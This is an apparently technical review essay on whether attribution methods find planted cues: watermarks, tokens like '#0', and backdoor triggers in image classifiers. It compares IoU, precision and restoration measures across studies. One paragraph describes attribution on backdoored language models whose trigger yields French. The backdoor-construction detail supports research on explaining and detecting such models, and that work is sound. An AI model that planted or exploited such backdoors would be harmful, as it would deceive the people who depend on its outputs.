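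Looking at many heat maps together can help reveal a weak cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark in a task with zebras and horses and ranked 12 parts of the pictures by their average attribution over a whole test set. In a model trained with the watermark on 25% of images, accuracy with and without it differed by only 3.6%, which a developer who looked only at accuracy might have dismissed. Yet the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 among the 12 parts.

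### When the cue is all the model has to go on

In the experiments with randomly reassigned labels, only the cue predicted the class, so Zhou and colleagues could be stricter about what a heat map should show. They measured the share of a map's total score that falls inside the region the cue can occupy:

attribution share = sum of |score| inside the region / sum of |score| over the whole picture

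If a model relies almost entirely on the cue, a heat map should put close to 100% of its score on the cue's region. A map of random noise would put a share there equal to the fraction of the picture the region covers. Of five methods (gradients, smoothed gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), SHAP did best, with 69% of its score on regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. That is well above the 40% expected from noise, but nearly a third of the score still fell on pixels that couldn't have helped the model.

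The results depended heavily on the cue. The methods often detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence, although both indicated the right class. Zhou and colleagues think the model checks for the watermark and defaults to the other class if there is none. LIME can hide an existing watermark but can't add a missing one, so it can't measure what the absence contributed.

They also varied how easy the cues were to see, for instance by changing the watermark's font size. A good heat map should mark a faint watermark as strongly as a bold one if the model depends on both. Most methods showed no consistent trend, but SHAP did better with the bold ones. SHAP's result is unfortunate because users mostly need help with artefacts they wouldn't spot themselves.

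Real models often have two sources of evidence, which makes the correct heat map less obvious. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate the minimum share of credit the cue should get. Suppose 80% of pictures keep their original label, and a near-perfect model can use both the bird and the cue. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, the cue alone gives 100%, and the bird alone gives at most 80%. The cue adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes after the bird, for an average of at least 35. The bird adds at most 30 points if it comes first and none if it comes after the cue, for an average of at most 15. The cue should therefore get at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. As the original labels became more informative, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell, as the theory allows, and gradients stayed within the predicted range for pictures that had the watermark.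 For the other kinds of cue, no method followed the pattern.

Fully synthetic tests avoid this uncertainty. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses such tests but acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside real datasets and the networks trained on them. Zhou and colleagues prefer to stay close to the real task. They advise developers to train a model that is certain to use a known cue and test the chosen tool on it before using the tool on the model they care about.

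### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on text, with three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token, "#0" or "#1", gives the label. In the second, that token gives the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the third, both tokens are present and their order gives the label. They planted each shortcut in three datasets: film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained two kinds of model on each dataset: an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence, and BERT, a transformer.

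For text, the tool must also reduce each token's gradient to one score, because a language model represents a token as a list of numbers and the gradient is therefore a list too. The tool can use the L2 norm, which is the gradient's length as a vector, or the plain average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel out. For a gradient of (3, −3, 0), the L2 norm is about 4.2 and the average is 0. A third option, gradient times input, multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the token's own list and adds up the results.

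Each tool's score is its precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of its ranking. Suppose the order of two planted tokens determines the label. If a tool's two highest-scoring tokens are "#0", which is planted, and "dull", which is not, its precision on that text is 0.5. The table shows precision on the short film reviews for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair.

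| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | about 0.4 on all three |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 |

The L2 norm is almost perfect for BERT but finds only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient times input does far better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its connections let signals skip layers.

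A tool that passes the easy test can still fail a slightly harder one. On the long reviews, gradient times input found the single token in the LSTM every time, but its precision dropped to 0.35 when the token counted only in context. Precision also doesn't show how far down the ranking a tool places the tokens it misses. For ordered pairs in the Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm and the average had similar precision on the LSTM (0.56 and 0.60), but to find both tokens a user would have had to read 13 words down the L2 norm's ranking and 21 down the average's.

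Small choices in the set-up mattered as much as the choice of method. Switching from the average to the L2 norm raised precision on BERT from about 0.4 to nearly 1. For integrated gradients, the baseline mattered most. On BERT, precision for the single token in long reviews was 0.59 with a list of zeros as the baseline and 0.99 with the mask token, which stands for a hidden word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a reason: a model never learns during training that a list of zeros means missing information. A model trained to fill in masked words does learn this about the mask token. *DBR* (2025) still uses the zero baseline to look for real shortcuts, but it scores tokens by the L2 norm, and Bastings and colleagues didn't test that combination.

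LIME was the most reliable method across both models when it had enough altered texts to learn from. On BERT, it found the single planted token in the Wikipedia comments 67% of the time with 100 altered texts and 98% of the time with 1,000.

All of these figures come from a single training run per model, which is a weakness because results can change greatly between runs. Zhou and colleagues showed this by rewriting beer reviews so that the articles in the first half, "a" or "the", indicated the label and the articles in the second half were unrelated to it. They examined attention, the weights a model gives to different words as it combines them, which some researchers read as an explanation. In the first run, attention fell only on the articles that mattered, a result that would have led anyone who stopped there to recommend attention as an explanation. Over 11 runs, however, those articles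 received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, although every model was more than 97% accurate.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. When every article in the review revealed the label, nearly all of these models selected the right words. When only half of the articles did, the models sometimes missed the informative articles and selected the uninformative ones, which could lead a user to attribute the prediction to the wrong words.

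### Attribution in larger language models

The same methods are still the standard baselines for much larger models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with gradient times input, LIME, occlusion and others on six language models. Its tests have no planted answer, and one is the text equivalent of blanking out the pixels that a heat map highlights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a bias in some tests of this kind. A method that gives higher scores on average can leave more of the text in place, and may then look more accurate only because the model receives more text. Checking the ranking against a planted word would avoid that bias.

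*LLM Forensics* (2026) applies gradient attribution to internal features of backdoored language models, including some whose backdoor produces French. Some late-layer features score highly because they help the model write French, but changing them doesn't control the backdoor. The researchers therefore treat attribution as supporting evidence and also remove or amplify the features to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

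## Does the model learn the same pattern that was planted?

Lin and colleagues graded heat maps against the outline of the trigger they had stamped on each picture, which assumes that the model uses the whole trigger. But training rewards the model only for giving the target label when the trigger is present, and part of the trigger may be enough for that. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* that a model may learn only part of the trigger, or respond to patterns that nobody planted. A test can then mark a heat map wrong even though it correctly shows what the model uses.

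### How a correct heat map can fail

Suppose a researcher plants a 20 × 20 pixel square, and the model learns to check only a 10 × 10 corner of it. A perfect heat map marks only those 100 pixels, so its IoU with the full square is 100/400 = 0.25. A worse heat map that marks the whole square scores 1.00, even though three quarters of the pixels it marks have no effect on the output.

A high attack success rate doesn't rule out that the model learned only a corner of the square. When the researcher stamps the whole square, she also stamps the corner, so the success rate is the same whether the model uses 100 pixels or all 400. To find out which, she would have to stamp fragments of the square and measure the success rate of each.

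Sometimes more than one answer is correct. If either half of the square is enough to produce the output "tench", a method that covers one half at a time gives both a score of zero, because the model doesn't need either half while the other is there. A Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, because together they account for the whole effect. This redundancy may be why removing the part that Grad-CAM marked didn't always disable Lin and colleagues' triggers.

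### Changing the scoring rule

Ya and colleagues also criticise how Lin and colleagues calculated their scores, and they changed three things:

- They took absolute values for all the gradient methods. Lin and colleagues had done this for only some of them.
- They selected as many pixels as the trigger contains, starting with the highest-scoring one. Lin and colleagues had kept every pixel above a fixed threshold, which can have very different effects from one picture to the next.
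- They compared the selected pixels with the trigger directly, without drawing a box around them.

According to Ya and colleagues, replacing the threshold had the largest effect.

They tested the same seven methods on two sets of small pictures: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB, which has German traffic signs. For each set they poisoned four classifiers with a square or a compass-like pattern, placed in the corner or at a random position. The table gives each method's average rank by IoU, where 1 is best and 7 is worst, with CIFAR-10 first and GTSRB second. The last two columns come from their later experiments on alternative triggers.

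| Method | Old scoring | New scoring | New scoring, synthesised triggers | New scoring, alternatives suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 / 6.50 | 1.00 / 1.25 | 2.00 / 3.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 / 2.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 1.67 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 / 2.25 | 3.00 / 2.75 | 2.00 / 1.33 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| Gradients | 5.25 / 2.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.67 / 4.00 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
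| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 / 3.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.67 / 4.00 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 / 3.75 | 4.50 / 5.00 | 5.67 / 6.00 | 5.00 / 6.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 / 6.50 | 7.00 / 7.00 | 6.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 6.00 |

The new scoring moved LIME from joint last place to first on both datasets. The rest of the order changed much less, with occlusion and feature ablation still near the top and Grad-CAM still at the bottom.

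For the corner square on CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU rose from 0.002 under the old scoring to 0.979. The square covers 9 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, so even a box around the entire picture would have scored 0.009. The old boxes must usually have missed at least part of the trigger. On the larger photographs that Lin and colleagues used, the old scoring often gave LIME an IoU of about 0.5, so it seems to have given LIME very low scores mainly on small pictures.

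Ya and colleagues consider the new scoring more faithful because it ranks the methods similarly on both datasets. This is weak evidence, because a biased scoring rule can also give consistent results. LIME scores whole segments of a picture, and a solid white square probably forms a segment of its own. Once LIME finds that segment, it gets all nine pixels right. It might do worse on a trigger that blends into the photograph.

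Another oddity in the new results is that gradients and guided backpropagation have identical IoUs, to three decimal places, on all eight models. This is hard to explain if the two methods produced different heat maps.

The new scoring also makes partial learning a bigger problem. If the model uses only the 10 × 10 corner, the perfect map gives a positive score to 100 pixels, but the rule selects 400. The other 300 must be pixels with a score of zero, most of which lie outside the trigger. If all 300 are outside it, the IoU is 100/700, or 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the 100 pixels alone.

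### Whether to count negative scores

Taking absolute values makes sense for gradients, because the sign only shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class's score. In LIME, however, a negative weight means that a segment counts against the output. On a stamped photograph of a harvester, the harvester might count against "tench" more strongly than the square counts for it. Ranking segments by absolute value would then put the harvester first, although the square caused the model to output "tench".

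Ignoring negative scores can cause the opposite error, making a good explanation look bad. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows this for tests that remove the highest-scoring features from the pictures and retrain the model on what is left. A large drop in accuracy counts as evidence of a good explanation. But features with strongly negative scores stay in the pictures, and some of them are informative about the right class, though even more so about another class. The retrained model can learn from these features, so its accuracy stays high even though the explanation is good.

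Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a kite and the scores that integrated gradients assigned to it. Removing 90% of the features by the usual rule left parts of the kite with negative scores visible. Removing features by the absolute value of their scores instead lowered accuracy to 6% below the result of random removal, as one would expect if the scores had identified the relevant features.

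A feature can even get a negative score when it raises the model's raw output for the class, called a logit. Classifiers usually convert logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a model has two classes, "kite" and "eagle", whose logits are both 0, so each has a probability of 50%. A feature then adds 1 to the "kite" logit and 3 to the "eagle" logit. The probability of "kite" falls to e¹/(e¹ + e³), or about 12%. The feature therefore gets a positive score in an explanation of the "kite" logit but a negative score in an explanation of the "kite" probability. Yang and colleagues warn that the choice of output to explain, and how the scores are processed afterwards, can make comparisons between methods unreliable.

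Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-ranked features and removing the rest before retraining. This tests whether an explanation found features that influence the model's decisions. The usual procedure tests whether it found every feature that could help with the task, a much stricter requirement that a correct explanation of the model may not meet.

### Other patterns that set off the same backdoor

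Trigger generalisation means that patterns other than the planted one set off the same backdoor. Ya and colleagues looked for it in models poisoned with the white square. Starting from random patterns, they used Neural Cleanse to construct 1,000 patterns that push the model towards the target label. They measured how far each pattern was from the square using Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each pixel in one pattern to the nearest pixel in the other. Many patterns were far from the square but pushed the model towards the target label more strongly than the square did.

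Ya and colleagues then repeated the heat-map test with three of these synthesised patterns for each dataset, treating each pattern's pixels as the right answer. In one example, LIME's IoU fell from 1.00 with the planted trigger to 0.13 with a synthesised one, while feature ablation's rose from 0.42 to 0.50, reversing their order even though the model was the same. On average across the three patterns, LIME lost its clear lead on CIFAR-10 and fell to third on the traffic signs, but LIME, occlusion and feature ablation remained the best three methods on both datasets.

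The scores changed far more than the ranks. On CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU was at least 0.96 for every planted trigger and between 0.07 and 0.31 for the synthesised ones. But a synthesised pattern isn't a reliable ground truth either, because it may contain pixels the model ignores. A low score could come from those pixels or from an incorrect heat map.

Ya and colleagues conclude that trigger generalisation makes the original test unreliable. This seems too strong for a test on stamped pictures. The square is still the only difference between the stamped and unstamped versions, even if many other patterns would have had the same effect, and a pattern can't influence the output for a picture that doesn't contain it. Alternative triggers are a much bigger problem for tools that have to recover a trigger from the model, because these tools can find a pattern that works but isn't the planted one.

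### Training the model to ignore alternatives

Ya and colleagues' remedy is to search for alternative triggers during training and teach the model to ignore them. They call it a generalisation-limited backdoor watermark. In each round, an algorithm first looks for the strongest alternative that overlaps with at most 5% of the planted trigger. It rejects candidates that are more than twice the size of the planted trigger or much less effective. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the sum of three losses, each of which measures how far the model's output is from the desired label:

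total loss = loss(clean picture, true label) + loss(picture with planted trigger, target label) + loss(picture with alternative trigger, true label)

The last term trains the model to give the ordinary answer when the input contains the alternative. In the next round, the algorithm searches the adjusted model for another alternative.

They also tried a simpler version that penalised alternatives according to their distance from the planted trigger. It worked on the traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 the remaining alternatives were even further from the planted trigger than in an ordinary poisoned model. This was apparently because the search had mostly produced weak patterns or ones too similar to the original.

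To check the full method, Ya and colleagues searched the finished models for triggers that still worked and measured what share overlapped enough with the planted one. On CIFAR-10, this share rose from 42% to 100% when they searched with Neural Cleanse, from 19% to 83% with TABOR, and from 10% to 100% with Pixel Backdoor. TABOR and Pixel Backdoor had not been used in the training. On the traffic signs, the share was already between 83% and 90% in ordinary poisoned models, so there was less to improve.

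These comparisons probably overstate the improvement, because the search settings differed between models. On CIFAR-10, Ya and colleagues gave more than 1,000 times as much weight to the term that keeps Neural Cleanse's patterns small when they searched the specially trained model as when they searched the ordinary one. They chose the weight for each model that produced the best patterns. But smaller patterns tend to have a smaller Chamfer distance, and a very large pattern can't have a high IoU with a nine-pixel square even if it covers the whole square.

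The method also made the models less accurate. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 78.3%, and on the traffic signs it fell from 97.6% to 93.9%. Ya and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models will be used only to test heat maps. But the results are meant to predict how well heat maps work on ordinary models, and a model that makes so many more mistakes is a less convincing substitute. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell less, to 87.8%, when the trigger was a square 5 pixels wide instead of 3.

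More importantly, the remedy doesn't address partial learning. The algorithm uses only alternatives that barely overlap with the planted trigger. A 10 × 10 corner covers 25% of a 20 × 20 square, which is too much overlap, so the algorithm would never train the model to ignore the corner when it appears alone. The measure of success wouldn't reveal the problem either. On CIFAR-10, Ya and colleagues count a trigger as close to the planted one if their IoU is above 0.3. A pattern of three of the square's nine pixels has an IoU of 0.33, so it would pass.

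The special training also barely changed the ranking of heat maps. LIME came first, occlusion second and feature ablation third on both datasets, as they had on ordinary poisoned models with the new scoring. In these experiments, changing the scoring method made a much bigger difference than removing alternative triggers.

### Restoring the clean pixels

Testers can also deal with partial learning by measuring what the model does when they remove the pixels that a heat map marks. Yang and colleagues do this in their benchmark, BackX. They argue that a reliable benchmark should meet several fidelity criteria. For example, it should leave the model under test unchanged, separate the effect of missing information from that of an unfamiliar picture, and let the tester verify which features caused the output.

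BackX uses a clean version and a triggered version of the same picture. The tester computes a heat map for the triggered version and puts clean pixels back where the scores are highest. This requires no retraining, and it leaves no grey or black holes because the replacement pixels come from the original photograph. A partly restored picture may contain a fragment of the trigger, which is unusual, but the rest is an ordinary photograph. Lin and colleagues had also put back clean pixels, but they restored everything inside a box, so their result depended on how well the box fitted.

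Yang and colleagues use two measures. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the heat map marks. Fractional logit change measures how much the model's raw score for the target label changes when the tester restores the marked pixels.

The earlier model that uses only a 10 × 10 corner of a 20 × 20 square might have a logit for "tench" of 2 on the clean picture and 12 on the stamped one. A heat map that marks only the corner has a trigger recall of 100/400, or 0.25. But restoring those 100 pixels lowers the logit from 12 to 2, which removes the whole effect of the trigger. The map therefore found everything the model was using, even though its recall is low. A tester who sees low recall together with a full drop in the logit has good reason to think that the model learned only part of the trigger.

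The logit is harder to interpret when either half of the square is enough on its own. Restoring the left half leaves the logit at 12, even though the model can use that half. The logit falls only when the tester restores pixels from both halves. A correct heat map that happens to rank one half above the other therefore gets no credit until the tester reaches the lower-ranked half.

The first version of BackX, from May 2024, compared nine attribution methods on images but left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion. LIME and occlusion took the top two places in Ya and colleagues' final ranking, and SHAP did best in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. The first BackX ranking therefore doesn't show whether its top method is better than these three, or whether LIME's rise from last place to first was justified.

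### Building the answer into the data

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generate pictures in which only certain shapes carry information about the label, instead of adding a cue to photographs that already contain useful information. Each picture is 64 pixels wide and contains a T, an L or both, each built from four blocks, on a background of noise or a photograph. In the simplest task, a T near the top left corner means one class and an L near the bottom right corner means the other. In another task, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In a third, every picture contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The picture belongs to one class if both shapes are added or both are subtracted, and to the other class otherwise, so neither shape reveals the class by itself.

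Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three types of model and compared them with baselines that ignore the model. No method was consistently best. When the background was smooth noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of the methods on the task with moving shapes and the task with both shapes. A convolutional network, the kind of model usually used to classify photographs, got 100% of the test pictures right on both tasks, so a failure to learn the task doesn't explain the heat maps' poor scores. However, Clark and colleagues warn that the moving shapes stand out unusually clearly from the background, which probably helps an edge detector.

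They also acknowledge that a model may use only some of the informative pixels, and that a heat map showing only those would be equally correct. Two of their measures allow for this. The earth mover's distance measures how far a tester would have to move the heat map's scores across the picture to reproduce the shape. A map that marks only part of the shape loses less on this measure than on a count of the informative pixels it finds. Importance mass accuracy is Zhou and colleagues' attribution share, with the informative pixels as the region. If 400 pixels are informative and the map puts its entire score on 100 of them, the importance mass accuracy is 1. But a map that marks a single informative pixel also scores 1, even if the model uses all 400.

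A harder problem is that a model can rely on pixels that carry no information about the label on their own. Suppose pixel A contains a signal of 1 plus noise of 5, and pixel B, in the background, contains only the same noise. The model can recover the signal by subtracting B from A, since 6 − 5 = 1. Statisticians call a feature like B a suppressor variable. Smooth backgrounds produce many of them, because neighbouring pixels have similar noise.

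Clark and colleagues count any score on B as an error because they require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label. This is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are related to a disease. But an engineer who wants to know what the model uses needs the explanation to include B. Cai and colleagues similarly note that attribution describes what a model has learned, which may not match how useful each feature is in the data. A tester who generates the data therefore knows which pixels are informative, but still doesn't know which ones the model uses.

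### How much of the known answer survives

If stamping a trigger reliably changes the output, and a matched clean model doesn't react the same way, the tester knows that the stamped region contains something the model learned to rely on. A heat map with nearly all its score elsewhere, like the one that highlighted the hay, has missed the cause of the change. This is true even if the model learned only part of the trigger or also responds to similar patterns.

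The tester knows much less about which pixels inside the region matter. An IoU of 0.5 could come from a poor heat map or from a good map of a model that uses half the trigger. Small differences in IoU between methods therefore mean little unless the tester has checked which fragments of the trigger work on their own. The share of the heat map's score that falls inside the region is a safer measure, because it doesn't penalise a map for leaving out parts the model ignores. The tester can also restore the clean pixels in the marked part and check whether this removes the trigger's effect.

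Planted words leave less room for this kind of doubt, because a model can't learn only part of a single token such as "#0" the way it can learn only one corner of a square. In Data Staining, a method from Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), the tester trains a text classifier to make a systematic error, without inserting anything into the inputs, and checks whether an explanation reveals the bias. A simple greedy method did better than more complex ones in a comparison that included LIME and SHAP. The tester still has to check that the classifier learned the intended error, because it could make many of the same mistakes by relying on other words that tend to appear in those texts.

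## Do explanations reveal a cue that the user does not know about?

Explanations have rarely led people to reject a model because of a cue nobody told them about. Software can detect differences that people miss, but in the main test of this, the software had already been trained on models that relied on the same cue.

A user may not act on a cue even when a heat map marks it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on the pictures of birds and dogs that Zhou and colleagues later re-examined. All the birds were against a sky background, and all the dogs were in a bamboo forest. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heat maps showed the background was a problem.

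That conclusion depends partly on which mask is treated as the correct answer. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the picture, had a similarity of only 0.075 to a plain mask of the background. Its similarity rose to 0.98, the highest of all, when the mask was weighted by VarGrad's own heat map for the background alone. The weighted mask is lenient because a method that wrongly marks one patch of sky can mark the same patch in both heat maps.

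Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture) and 3 with integrated gradients. For a normal model, the medians were 4, 4 and 3.

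Most testers said that the heat maps for the model with a shortcut did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected models with other defects, such as wrong training labels, much more firmly, mainly because they could see wrong predictions. A model with a shortcut does not make such visible errors while the shortcut works. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the testers may have relied on predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves.

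### Comparing models with and without the cue

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) distinguished between users who have an input with the cue and users who don't. They compared models that relied on a tag, stripes or a blurred background with normal models, after checking both kinds with the spurious score. The comparisons for the tag in hand X-rays are below.

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | Better result |
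|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Reliant model, tagged X-ray | A map that marks only the tag | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | Reliant model, untagged X-ray | Normal model, untagged X-ray | Low similarity |
| False alarm | Normal model, tagged X-ray | Reliant model, tagged X-ray | Low similarity |

The cause-for-concern measure covers cases in which an engineer has only untagged X-rays. The false-alarm measure covers cases in which an explanation makes a normal model look as if it relied on the tag.

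Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score for how alike two images look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Each cell below gives the result for the tag, then the blur.

| Task and measure | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
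| Hands, known signal | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Hands, cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| Hands, false alarm | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| Knees, known signal | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Knees, cause for concern | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
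| Knees, false alarm | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| Dogs, known signal | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.35 |
| Dogs, cause for concern | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| Dogs, false alarm | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

When the input contained the tag, the heat maps marked it fairly well. Guided backpropagation did best, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores for the tag. This fits the earlier finding that its maps tend to reproduce the input whether or not the model uses it.

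The other methods also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' heat maps with a map that marks only the tag. For gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal models and 0.71 for the models that relied on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether her model relied on it.

Known-signal scores for the blur were much worse, at 0.13 to 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps can't reliably reveal this cue even to someone looking for it. But another table in their appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays, in what appears to be the same comparison, so the failure on the blur is less certain than it appears from the main result.

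The cause-for-concern scores are the hardest to interpret. Most of the tag's scores are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale. The reliant and normal models' heat maps therefore looked quite different on untagged pictures, which ought to help the engineer. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heat maps don't reveal an unknown tag.

A heat map can look unusual without suggesting a hospital tag. Two normal models can also produce different heat maps by chance. The cause-for-concern measure doesn't subtract this ordinary variation, so a score of 0.35 doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tag. The engineer has only one model, so she can't make the comparison herself.

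### Concepts and training examples

Concept activation depends on what the user thinks to test. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used six concepts that a radiologist would inspect, including the wrist and several finger joints, and added the planted cues. A certified radiologist marked these regions, giving 325 example images per concept. They calculated TCAV scores and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

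When the cue was among the concepts tested, the scores revealed the model's reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the anatomical concepts, the test found no significant difference between reliant and normal models for any of the three cues. An engineer who didn't know about the hospital tag would have had no reason to test it alongside the wrist and the finger joints. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but any difference was too small for this test to detect.

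The false-alarm test for TCAV also found no significant difference. That would be a bad sign for heat maps, but Adebayo and colleagues report that the normal models showed no reliance on the cues, and they conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms.

They also tried ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts, so the user doesn't have to think of the cue. The segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. If no segment matches the cue, the later steps are unlikely to produce it as a concept.

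Training-point ranking doesn't require the user to name the cue, but she has to start from the right input. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training examples with influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(training)

Here g is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's weights, and H describes how the slope of the training error changes as the weights change. For a model with a single weight, if g is 2 for the test example and 3 for the training example, and H is 6, the influence is −2 × 3 / 6 = −1. Counting the training example more heavily during training would therefore reduce the error on the test example.

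This calculation takes a lot of computation and can be inaccurate for a deep network, so Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. The rankings therefore describe the linear model, which closely approximates the network.

When the test input had a cue, more of the top-ranked training examples also had it if the model relied on the cue than if it did not, even when the cue was the blur. But the user has to choose an input with the cue and then notice what the top examples have in common.

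The usual quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked examples in the same class as the test input, can even make a faulty model look better than a normal one. Suppose an engineer examines a tagged X-ray of a child before puberty. For a normal model, seven of the ten top-ranked X-rays might come from that age group. For a model that relies on the tag, all ten might be tagged and therefore from that age group, since no other group has tags. The faulty model would score 100% and the normal one 70%. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give users false confidence in the faulty model.

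### How users rated the models

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, training-point rankings or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals.

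The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result in the original table.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, reliant model | Told, normal model | Told, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the three explanations led uninformed participants to reject the reliant model. Each lowered the median rating from 4 without an explanation to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose testers are undecided may well deploy the model.

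Training-point ranking also lowered the normal model's median rating to 3, so it may simply have made people more cautious about both models. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, uninformed participants rated the reliant model one point below the normal one, a small sign that they noticed something.

Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the reliant model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible cues. A warning without an explanation didn't help, as the reliant model's median rating was still 4. TCAV may have worked better because it scores a named concept, whereas people have to interpret a heat map themselves. But someone had to suspect the cue before defining the concept.

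Participants in a more recent study, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), received similar help. Their instructions explained shortcuts with the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. They then marked the concepts in a list that seemed irrelevant. For one of the two models they examined, the researchers had added some possibly spurious concepts to this list. Success at this task would show that people can pick a suspicious concept from a list, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

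*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people tried to predict a classifier's decisions, including decisions about photographs of huskies. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse. A tool that fails to reveal a cue may therefore leave its user worse off than having no tool.

### The chance of seeing the cue

In some studies, users see only inputs that contain the defect. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticizes this setup for assuming that users have already chosen the right examples.

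How much this matters depends on how common the cue is. If it appears in 1% of the available pictures, an engineer who inspects 50 random heat maps has about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If it appears in one picture in 3,000, as many of Casper and colleagues' triggers did, her chance is less than 2%.

Shortcuts that accompany a whole class are much easier to find. Someone with access to Adebayo and colleagues' training X-rays of hands would almost certainly see the tag, although she might not realise it mattered. The cause-for-concern measure therefore applies to a fairly specific situation, in which the engineer receives a finished model and has only X-rays from elsewhere.

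### Allowing for ordinary differences between models

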